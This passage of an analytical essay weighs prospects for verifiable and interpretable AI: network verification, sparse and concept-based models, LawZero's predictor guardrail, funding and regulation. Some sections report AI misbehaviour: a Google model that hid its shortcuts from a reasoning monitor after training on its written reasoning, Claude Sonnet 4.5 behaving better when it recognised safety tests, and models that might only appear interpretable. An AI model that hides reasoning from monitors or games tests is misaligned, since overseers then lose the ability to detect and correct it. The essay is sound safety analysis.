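- If x is at least 3, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives x − 1, which is between 2 and 3.

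The fan speed is therefore between 2 and 3 for every possible reading, including all the fractions that a tester could never finish trying.

Splitting on another neuron doubles the number of cases. Two neurons have four on/off combinations, while 300 have about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these by tightening the ranges until only a few neurons could still be either on or off, then splitting on those.

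The best-known networks with such proofs belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers replaced a table of about 2 gigabytes with 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores five possible instructions. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within the distances and speeds they specified. They also found an input that made one network violate a different requirement.

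These proofs required no sacrifice in capability, because the engineers had trained the networks in the ordinary way and kept them small to save memory. But the researchers checked only ten properties, which fall well short of a full specification for avoiding collisions.

Some of the 2017 proofs took hours. ACAS Xu has since become a standard benchmark for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 186 problems about these networks with a total time limit of six hours, an average of about two minutes each. Most of the teams come from universities, and CEA, the French commission that built Caveat for aircraft software, also takes part.

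The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest openly available language models have about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The gap between these models and the networks that tools can verify may be even larger, because the organisers set VGG16 as a problem, and a tool may fail to solve it. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to bound than VGG16's simpler layers. The competition's image-recognition transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

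Specifying what to prove is probably a worse obstacle than size. ACAS Xu's engineers could describe a dangerous situation with a few distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can describe in pixels every picture that contains a pedestrian. Verifying an image classifier therefore typically means checking whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph could change the classifier's answer. The resulting proof covers only that photograph and its near copies. An equivalent proof for a language model would cover only slight variations on a single prompt.

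Developers can train image networks to make these proofs easier, but the networks become much less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. Networks trained with the best methods published by 2024 for proving resistance to pixel changes of about 3 per cent classified only a little over half correctly. The methods could prove that the correct answer was stable for about a third of all the images.

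A verifier can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one, so one mistake cancels fifteen correct answers. Rounding is a particular problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Under earlier rules, one tool could prove a property and another submit a counterexample to it, and the judges might have had to accept both. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026 but acknowledge that results very close to a limit can still depend on how a particular computer rounds.

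Verifiers now take less work to build. Vibecheck, the tool that came second, took two researchers at Stony Brook University two months to build, with Anthropic's Claude writing the code.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary language model, a typical neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections in small models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). During training, they forced most of the weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) to zero. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000.

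They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error, or "loss", at 0.15. A loss of 0.15 means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The part that remained, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary one that predicted code equally well overall.

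One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the model locates the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled only this circuit, the model did badly at the task.

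A circuit for counting brackets shows why it is useful to know how a model works. The model distinguishes a list from a list within a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets in a text of 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but in a text of 100 symbols they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so studying the readable model revealed a weakness that they shared.

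This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, but they only inspected it and did not prove a limit on what the model would do. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some of the neurons also have functions outside the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can describe the individual roles of a substantial share of the remaining weights, far more than in an ordinary model. But a single weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so knowing its role in one may not be enough.

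A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the ordinary model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion. This is partly because AI chips are fast at multiplying full grids of numbers and save little time when zeros are scattered through the grid.

Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the penalty, but think these networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore rule out building frontier models this way. They hope instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which researchers could study for patterns that also occur in larger systems.

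### Guide Labs' concept-based model

Guide Labs accepts less complete readability and gives up much less capability to get it. Its paper *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a "concept module" that turns the model's internal activity into a list of named concepts, such as "legal language", before the model chooses its next word. Suppose the word "plaintiff" gets a score of 5, of which 3.5 comes from "legal language", 0.7 from "formal tone" and 0.8 from activity outside the module. A user can see which concepts mattered and switch one off to change the output.

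In this example, the concepts supply 84 per cent of the score, close to the real average reported in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, which introduces the finished model. The rest of the score bypasses the concepts, so even the last step is not fully readable. The module also sits near the end of the network, so it can show that "legal language" was active but not how the earlier layers came to activate it.

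A LessWrong post with the same title, *Steerling-8B*, raises a more serious objection. Guide Labs appears to train the model to make its internal activity match the labels, and a model trained this way could learn to look interpretable while making its decisions in some other way. Guide Labs has shown examples in which switching off a concept removed unwanted content, so at least some concepts affect the output. But these examples don't show that a label covers everything its concept does. The "legal language" concept, for example, might also encode whether the user seems easy to mislead.

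According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average across a set of benchmarks, despite using less training compute. It also comes fairly close to models trained with two to ten times as much. This suggests a small capability penalty, but LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's frontier models. Comparing Steerling-8B with the same model trained on the same data without the concept module would measure the penalty better.

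### LawZero's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a "Scientist AI", which would make predictions but have no goals. Developers of current models first train them to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and then reward them for answers that get good results. Bengio worries that models learn hidden goals from both steps.

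*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes to training. First, a program would relabel the training data. If a website claims that a drug cures a disease, the data would record only that the author made this claim. The model would learn to estimate separately the probability that the drug works, by looking for the best explanation of all the evidence. Second, the developers would never reward the model for what happens after people act on its predictions.

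The predictor's first use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. If an AI agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate was too high. ARIA's gatekeeper would have done a similar job but required a proof rather than an estimate.

Bengio and colleagues do prove a theorem, about the training process:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

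All the predictors that training could start from can be grouped by how well they fit the data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The theorem is sound, but nobody knows C or R for a real system. The case for a tiny R is that a serious catastrophe would require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the guardrail wrongly approves ten separate steps, and it makes that mistake once in 100 times. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all ten would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If it wrongly classified a toxin as harmless, it might approve all ten steps. Training could also accidentally make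 some dangerous patterns far more common, which would make C large.

The theorem does not cover harm from misuse, hostile prompts, or honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling program must do but don't provide a finished one. The result is therefore a precise statement of what LawZero would have to show, but it can't yet be used to certify a system.

LawZero's published experiments don't fill this gap. In one study that LawZero describes, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could usually identify the affected sentence. This may help show whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it doesn't indicate how well a Scientist AI would make predictions.

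The capability penalty of LawZero's design is unknown. It could be large because LawZero rules out rewarding the predictor for real-world results, and developers use such rewards to teach current models to complete long tasks. A system that only guards another company's agent could avoid most of that loss, but it would still add running costs and block some harmless actions.

Funders have been generous despite this uncertainty. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences. A Gates Foundation grant brought the total above $35 million in August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany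 jointly committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero, more than twice the budget of ARIA's programme. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Reasoning in readable text

Frontier models already in use offer a weaker form of transparency, because they usually write out their reasoning before they answer. They do this partly because a language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take at once. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. People or other AI systems can also read these results and look for signs of cheating or deception.

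In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about forty co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to preserve this opportunity. They warned that it could disappear if developers trained models to make their reasoning look good, or switched to models that reason in hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that pass from one step to the next without becoming words.

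Hidden reasoning is tempting because a hidden state can hold far more information than a word. A word or part of a word chosen from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. Models may not be able to use all that capacity, but if they learned to use even a small part of it, companies that insisted on readable text could fall behind. So far, companies have had little reason to switch to hidden reasoning, since written reasoning has greatly improved models' results.

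The first of Korbak's dangers arose in a small experimental training run at Google, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

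Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. Its reasoning would have included 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have recorded a 10 per cent drop in shortcuts. The number missing from the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46.

In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

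Models may also differ in how well they could hide their reasoning if they had a motive to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control the content of its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist.

Monitoring therefore fails more dangerously than proof. The verifier in the fan example raised an alarm when its result was inconclusive, whereas a monitor that detects no problem raises no alarm, even if one exists.

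### Explaining the models that already exist

Interpretability researchers try to work out how an ordinary model produces its answers, usually after it has been trained. Unlike after-the-fact verification, this inspection doesn't yield proofs. It also doesn't reduce the model's capability, so a successful method would remove much of the need for sparse or concept-based models.

For several years, the most ambitious researchers hoped to explain a whole network this way. At least one leading team has since lowered its aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes his team's move to problems where it can use current models to test whether a method helps.

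One case that influenced him was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was taking a safety test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved more often. They learned that its good results depended partly on recognising the test, and they did so without a complete explanation of the model.

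Developers can also monitor a model with tools that translate some of its internal activity into words. These tools may detect something that the model does not mention in its written reasoning. But a translation can be wrong or incomplete, and nobody has a full description of the model to check it against. Developers might also make the tools less reliable by training models to produce reassuring translations, much as Google's penalty produced reassuring text.

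Scaling back the goal of fully explaining ordinary models makes models that are readable by design more attractive in principle, but no more efficient. As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary model and training a sparse one alongside it to imitate its internal steps. To save computing, the sparse model could cover only a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception. In early trials with four-layer models, the researchers changed a signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary one. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

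## What separated success from failure, and what carries over to frontier AI

Some builders kept using a verifiable design after the money or mandate ended, and others went back to their old methods. The table compares the main cases. It includes DARPA's speech contests, even though they moved researchers away from systems that people could read, because they are a rare example of a funder changing a whole field. The years run from first funding to routine use and are approximate, since few designs became routine on a particular date.

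| Case | Sponsor | Lever | Capability penalty | Who bore the cost of failure | Buyers | Installed base | Years to routine use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B method, Paris metro | RATP, SNCF | Tools, then a contract condition | Slower reactions, costly proof at first | RATP and passengers | One, later many | Small on a new line | About 15 | Two suppliers kept it, others did not adopt it |
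| Proof in aircraft software | France, EU, Airbus | Grants, certification credit | Restricted code, otherwise a saving | Aircraft makers, airlines, passengers | A few makers | Approved test processes | 10 to 18 | Established at Airbus, scattered elsewhere |
| A1 operating systems | US Defense Department | Grades, promised purchases | Long delays, missing features | Government agencies | Many agencies | Large | Never | Most makers gave up |
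| seL4 | Australia, DARPA | Grants | Labour of proof, missing drivers | Armed forces, car makers | Few | Very large | 17 since the proof, still a niche | Used in defence and some cars |
| Ada | US Defense Department | Requirement, law | Poor early compilers, later little in weapons | Defense Department | One department, many contractors | Large, in many languages | About 10 | Survives in critical systems |
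| Rust | Mozilla, later Google and others | Company funding | Time to learn the rules | Software makers and users | Many companies | Huge, but can stay in place | About 15 | Half of Android's net new systems code |
| Inherently safe reactors | Germany, US, South Africa, China | Research money, state-backed plants | Small units, dearer power | Mostly neighbours and taxpayers | A few state companies | Hundreds of water-cooled plants | Nearly 50 to a first commercial plant | A niche in China |
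| Fifth Generation | Japan's MITI | Research money | Special hardware | No safety-critical users | Almost none | Ordinary computers | Never | Companies did not adopt it |
| Speech contests | DARPA | Grants for the best score | None in accuracy | Hardly anyone | One funder | Small | A few | Spread through AI research |
| Explainable AI | DARPA | Grants | None if explanations came afterwards | Analysts and soldiers | None committed | Large | Not reached | Little effect on leading models |
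| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Grants | Not yet measured | The public | None committed | Very large | Too early | Narrowed in 2025 |

### Four explanations and the cases that fit them worst

With only eleven cases, many explanations will fit the successes, so it is more useful to test each explanation against the case it fits worst.

Ada is evidence against the idea that builders will adopt a verifiable design once it carries no penalty. It had lost most of its penalty in weapons software by 1996, yet contractors went on abandoning it. Other cases fit the idea better. Rust fits it well, Airbus found unit proof less work than unit testing, and the Siemens engineers on New York's Canarsie line thought that their formal method saved money overall. One could reasonably count the shortage of Ada programmers as part of the penalty, but if every reason for refusing a design counts, no case could disprove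 the idea.

A demanding buyer explains the success of line 14, where RATP required B in the contract. The lack of one helps explain why A1 operating systems failed, since agencies waived the strong requirements in their own tenders. Rust doesn't fit this explanation, because no buyer or regulator insisted on it, and governments recommended memory-safe languages only after Google had begun to switch. Ada doesn't fit it well either, because the Pentagon's insistence was not enough even with an act of Congress behind it. RATP had one contract to enforce, a supplier that had already worked on SACEM, and its own laboratory to check the software. The Pentagon had to enforce its rule across many projects that avoided Ada without asking for a waiver.

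Good tools are a more promising explanation. Sponsors paid for years of work on Rust, Astrée and B before most users arrived, whereas the Pentagon began requiring Ada while its compilers were still poor. But B's later history suggests that good tools are not enough. Its prover improved greatly, yet suppliers that had not already learned B still chose other methods. B still required experts, so its tools arguably never reached ordinary engineers. That is harder to argue for aircraft software, where manufacturers could buy mature tools but mostly kept their existing test processes.

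The successful projects also had narrow specifications. Engineers can state where a train may go or which memory a program may touch, but DARPA's explainable AI teams had no agreed test of whether a person understood a network. Reactors fit this explanation worst, because a narrow specification makes proof possible but doesn't give anyone a reason to buy the result. Few specifications are simpler than "the fuel stays below about 1,600 °C with the equipment switched off", and Chinese operators have tested much of this one on a real plant, but most utilities still order water-cooled reactors.

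### Who chose the design and who benefited

The column on who bore the cost of failure suggests a better explanation. Verifiable designs lasted where the organisation that chose them also received much of the benefit. RATP ran the trains whose software it wanted proved correct, Airbus saved on tests, and Google has to fix Android's flaws. By contrast, a utility that buys a safer reactor pays for a benefit that goes mostly to its neighbours. The Department of Defense stood to save on maintenance by using Ada, but its contractors had to find the programmers and pay for the training.

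It also helped when builders could keep what they already had. Google and Boeing were able to do this, but the customers for Digital's secure kernel were not.

This explanation also has a weakness, because aircraft makers other than Airbus would presumably save money too by replacing tests with proofs, yet few seem to have done so. The risk of delay from changing an approved process may be enough to explain their caution. But anyone who looks for a pattern after learning eleven outcomes will probably find one, so the explanation still needs to be tested on other cases.

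### The failures that nobody wrote up

The cases are also a biased sample. Engineers like to publish proofs that worked, but a company that tries a formal method and drops it has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose 100 companies try one and 20 succeed. If 18 of the successes and 8 of the failures lead to publications, a reader who finds all 26 accounts will conclude that the method works 69 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Large public failures such as the Fifth Generation project are easier to find, so the bias is probably worst for small private projects.

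Many of the favourable figures also come from people who built, bought or sold the technology, and most date from after a long period of spending on tools. They are a poor guide to what an early user would have to give up.

None of the eleven cases shows a whole field accepting a lasting loss of capability without being forced to. Business software comes closest. Programmers moved much of it to Java and similar languages, where garbage collection made programs slower and use more memory. But it also saved programmers a lot of work managing memory by hand, which sped up development, so the switch may well have been a net gain.

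Compulsion can make a field accept a large cost. Aircraft makers spend heavily on verifying software, and none can undercut the others by skipping that work, because the same regulators must approve all their aircraft. Most of the money goes to testing, though, so regulators have required assurance but let manufacturers decide whether to make their designs verifiable.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

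A funder who wants verifiable AI has to persuade researchers to work on it, and the best estimate of what that costs comes from medical research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set money aside for particular topics. Among about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, the scientist applied in only about one in 1,800.

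To measure how far each call was from a scientist's past work, Myers used an algorithm that compares the topics in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. He estimated that scientists needed about four times as much expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to accept a topic one standard deviation less similar to their past work. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

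One standard deviation is a small move. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a monkey vaccine against a relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, and that step takes a fourfold increase. Going from training language models to proving theorems about them would be a much larger change.

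According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists care far more about similarity to their past work than about the amount on offer. This is evidence against the simple model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which scientists move freely to whichever technology promises more profit. Myers also found that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than repay the extra cost of targeting, so targeted funding need not be wasteful.

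These figures may not carry over directly to AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a theorist needs little new equipment to change topic. But AI companies now offer very high salaries to compete for the same people. DARPA's speech contests began when researchers had few other sources of money, which must have made the researchers much easier to persuade.

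Students and people in neighbouring fields should be cheaper to recruit than established AI researchers. ARIA recruited some such people by funding mathematicians who already worked on category theory. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) suggests dedicated institutes, which can attract new students and keep specialists from several fields together long enough to collaborate. Longer grants may help less than funders hope. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without secure jobs.

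### ARIA's budget against $740 billion

In 2026 Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other capital equipment. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the same spending at up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total for the four companies is up to about $740 billion.

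ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, or about $78 million at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. The four companies' spending for 2026 is about 9,400 times that amount. If ARIA's money is spread over three and a half years, the companies' spending is about 33,000 times ARIA's annual spending. Even if everything that donors and governments have promised LawZero is added to ARIA's full commitment, the companies' 2026 spending is still more than 2,000 times the total.

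The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Capital spending includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and a data centre can run a proof tool as easily as a chatbot. But Japan's Fifth Generation project lost to ordinary computers when the country's electronics and communications industry was outspending it by only about 300 to one.

At Myers's figure of $1 million a year, ARIA's annual budget of about $22 million would shift the research of 22 established scientists slightly. That is far too few people to compete with the AI companies in building a new kind of frontier model. The budget could still pay for useful tools. The Atelier B programme cost only €3 million over five years, and its customers included suppliers that already wanted to use B. A small budget achieves much more if it makes something cheaper that people already want to use.

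### Decades of work in a field that changes every year

Rust took about 15 years to go from its first corporate funding to routine use at Google. At the end of 2011, 15 years before the end of 2026, AlexNet had not yet won the ImageNet contest, and hardly anyone outside universities worked on deep learning. A verifiable design that took as long as Rust would have to compete with AI systems that nobody can describe today.

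The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites two forecasts from 2025 that illustrate the problem. AI companies thought it could take five to ten years to reliably understand the inside of a model, while some experts expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. Either forecast could be badly wrong, but human-level AI would still come first unless it arrived several years later than forecast or the understanding came several years sooner.

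AI is also shortening some of the old delays, as it did for secunet's encryption module. If proofs become that quick in general, the slowest steps will be the ones that depend on institutions. The committee behind DO-178C took about six years to revise the standard for aircraft software, and more computing power would not have helped its members agree much faster. The Blacker network system took seven years from the start of development to its A1 rating.

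Rapid change may also create an opening. Jensen and colleagues think it "virtually inevitable" that another approach to AI will eventually replace today's. A new approach would start without the tools, skills and customers that protect the current one, and in Arthur's model this is when a small subsidy has the most effect. But the same change could make earlier work on verification useless. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) cites researcher Grace Kind's warning that a different architecture could send interpretability research back to "square one". Work on specifications and proof checkers is less exposed to this risk than work on the internal structure of transformers.

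### Government purchasing and outside auditors

Governments could use their own purchases to favour verifiable AI. The Federation of American Scientists wants US agencies to prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes work, and to count a poor understanding of how a system works as a cost when they compare bids. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable one costs $12 million. If the agency adds 25 per cent to the opaque system's price, it counts as $12.5 million and the interpretable system wins.

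It is hard to decide which system deserves the penalty. The Federation of American Scientists admits that ranking systems by interpretability is still difficult, and suggests that the US standards agency NIST start developing measures. Without a good measure, suppliers could win contracts with explanations that look convincing but reveal little. The purchasing agency could also promise in advance to buy any system that passes a stated test, but it can't make that promise until the test exists.

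Purchasing works best where the government is the main customer. The government is still the main customer for weapons, where Ada did best, but not for general AI models. Officials would also be tempted to waive a requirement for verifiability, as with the Orange Book, if the verifiable system were a year behind.

Outside auditors could influence AI companies more directly. In early December 2026, the White House met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had all signed its AI accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to "monitor model safety". Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

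The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Following these commitments would not require anyone to change how they build a model. An auditor can usefully check whether a company ran its tests and followed its own rules, but this only provides evidence about the company's conduct and samples of the model's behaviour.

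Audits could still become a reason to use proof if auditors gave credit for it. Suppose a company must show every few months that its AI agents cannot reach customers' passwords. It could repeat a long series of test attacks each time, or prove once that the software around the agents blocks access and rerun the proof after each change. The company saves money, as Airbus did, if the auditor accepts the proof in place of the attacks, but the proof is an extra expense if the auditor wants both.

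Critics think voluntary audits are too weak. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government. The history of the Orange Book supports the coalition on one point, which is that suppliers have little reason to invest when officials can waive a requirement under pressure.

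### Bills, liability and insurance

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

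As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three bills rely on evaluating models and none requires a verifiable design. A licence could still encourage verifiable designs if the regulator accepted proofs as evidence. Companies would then have a reason to verify at least the software that limits what a model can do. But a regulator can't demand proofs that nobody knows how to produce, so it would have to rely on tests for the models themselves.

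The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. This could help verifiable designs indirectly, because a developer loses less by choosing a slower method if its American rivals are also slowed, though foreign rivals would not be. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim calls a very long wait at the current pace of AI.

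None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should improve the chances of a vote.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule may encourage verifiable designs more than its safety standards do. It would make developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Suppose an AI agent causes $50 million of harm to third parties each year, and a verified guard costing $20 million a year would prevent half of it. A developer with no liability would gain nothing by buying the guard, but one with full liability would avoid $25 million in damages, more than the guard costs. The developer would then be more like RATP, bearing the cost of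 its own failures.

Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It also requires a court to trace the harm to a particular model. Since 1957, US law has limited what nuclear plant owners must pay after an accident, which is one more reason utilities had little to gain from an inherently safe reactor.

Insurers could turn liability into an annual premium. If an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, the fair premium is about $1 million. A proof that reduced the chance to one in 10,000 would save the owner $900,000 a year. Insurers couldn't confirm either figure from experience, because they would have to wait about 1,000 system-years for one claim, and companies replace their models long before that. They therefore need other evidence of safety. A proof would be unusually good evidence for the failures it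 covers, but insurers would still have to guess at the risk of other failures.

In Europe, the AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, but these duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They require risk management, documentation, human oversight and suitable accuracy, but not formal proof. Companies that follow official European technical standards will be presumed to comply, so the committees that write those standards could make proof worth paying for, much as DO-178C did. But the duties depend on how people use a system, so they would do little to change the design of a general assistant.

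### The case for funding verifiable AI now

The best reason to start early is that a crisis could suddenly make governments want verifiable systems. After a serious accident, a legislature could ban opaque AI from power stations or hospitals within weeks, but researchers couldn't create a substitute that quickly. Jensen and colleagues point out that public money supported neural networks for decades before anyone knew they would succeed. Funders deliberately supported them as one of a range of approaches, while companies tend to concentrate on what already works.

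Carchidi proposes that the US government spend $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. For example, a network might estimate the size of a tumour from a scan, and a set of rules might then choose a drug dose. Engineers could prove that the dose never exceeds a safe limit, whatever size the network estimates, but they could not prove that the estimate is correct.

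The total is about 0.2 per cent of the four companies' capital spending for 2026. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that makes governments demand such systems, and a 20 per cent chance that the programme produces a usable one that would not otherwise exist. The chance of both is 2 per cent, so the programme would break even if success were worth $75 billion. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how a programme that will probably fail can still be worth funding.

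Critics might say that neuro-symbolic AI is immature and that ordinary models will become reliable soon enough. Carchidi replies that neural networks were also a long shot in the 1980s, and that his proposal would add to private spending on machine learning without replacing it. This is a convincing defence of a modest bet, but it gives no particular reason to think that neuro-symbolic AI will succeed as neural networks did, since many other long shots from the 1980s failed.

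Safety-critical industries could provide the first buyers. The draft aviation standard excludes neural networks from functions whose failure could cause a crash, so a verifiable system for one of those functions would compete with conventional software, not a frontier model. It could be much less capable than a frontier model and still be the best product a regulator would approve. Inherently safe reactors lacked this advantage because regulators were willing to license their water-cooled rivals.

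Carchidi also doubts that people can rely on models' written reasoning. He cites an experiment at Arizona State University in which researchers trained three small models to find routes through a grid, using the worked steps of a separate program. The model that performed best had learned from steps the researchers had deliberately corrupted, so its own written steps could not have been a faithful account of how it found a route. Frontier models learn very differently, and their reasoning does reveal some shortcuts, as it did in Google's training run. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat readable text as a substitute for a design that people can verify.

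AI also strengthens the case by making proofs cheaper. As it does more of the labour, public money could go to work that AI companies have less reason to fund, such as specifications, independent checkers and tools that help people find missing assumptions.

### The case against

A developer that accepts a large penalty may lose its customers to one that does not, and the same applies to countries. Carchidi considers the objection that safety-critical research would distract the United States from its competition with China, and replies that powerful AI brings real progress only when people can trust it. He says nobody would accept air travel if one flight in five crashed. But people may not notice when an AI system misleads them, whereas passengers can see a crash and refuse to fly. Aviation authorities also hold competing manufacturers to similar standards, while no authority can make American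 and Chinese developers accept the same penalty.

The known computing penalties for readable language models are also very large. OpenAI's weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones. Assuming better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a developer using weight-sparse models would be about four to six years behind a competitor with the same budget. Guide Labs' model has a much smaller penalty but is also much less readable.

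Funding safety-critical niches might also miss the main danger. A formally verified controller for a train or a drug pump is useful, but it doesn't limit what a frontier model does elsewhere. The researchers who build such controllers could have worked on monitoring the models that companies already sell. Myers's results make this a serious drawback, because scientists who change topic are expensive to move again.

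Funders might do better to wait before spending heavily on proof automation, because a company could offer something better next year. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award largely for this reason. The argument for waiting is weaker for specifications and verifiable AI architectures, because companies have less commercial reason to develop them.

The hardest problem is that nobody can yet write an adequate specification for a general assistant, and faster provers would not solve it. A developer could prove that an assistant never outputs certain words or never opens certain files, and advertise it as verified, but the assistant could still give a patient dangerous advice without using any of those words.
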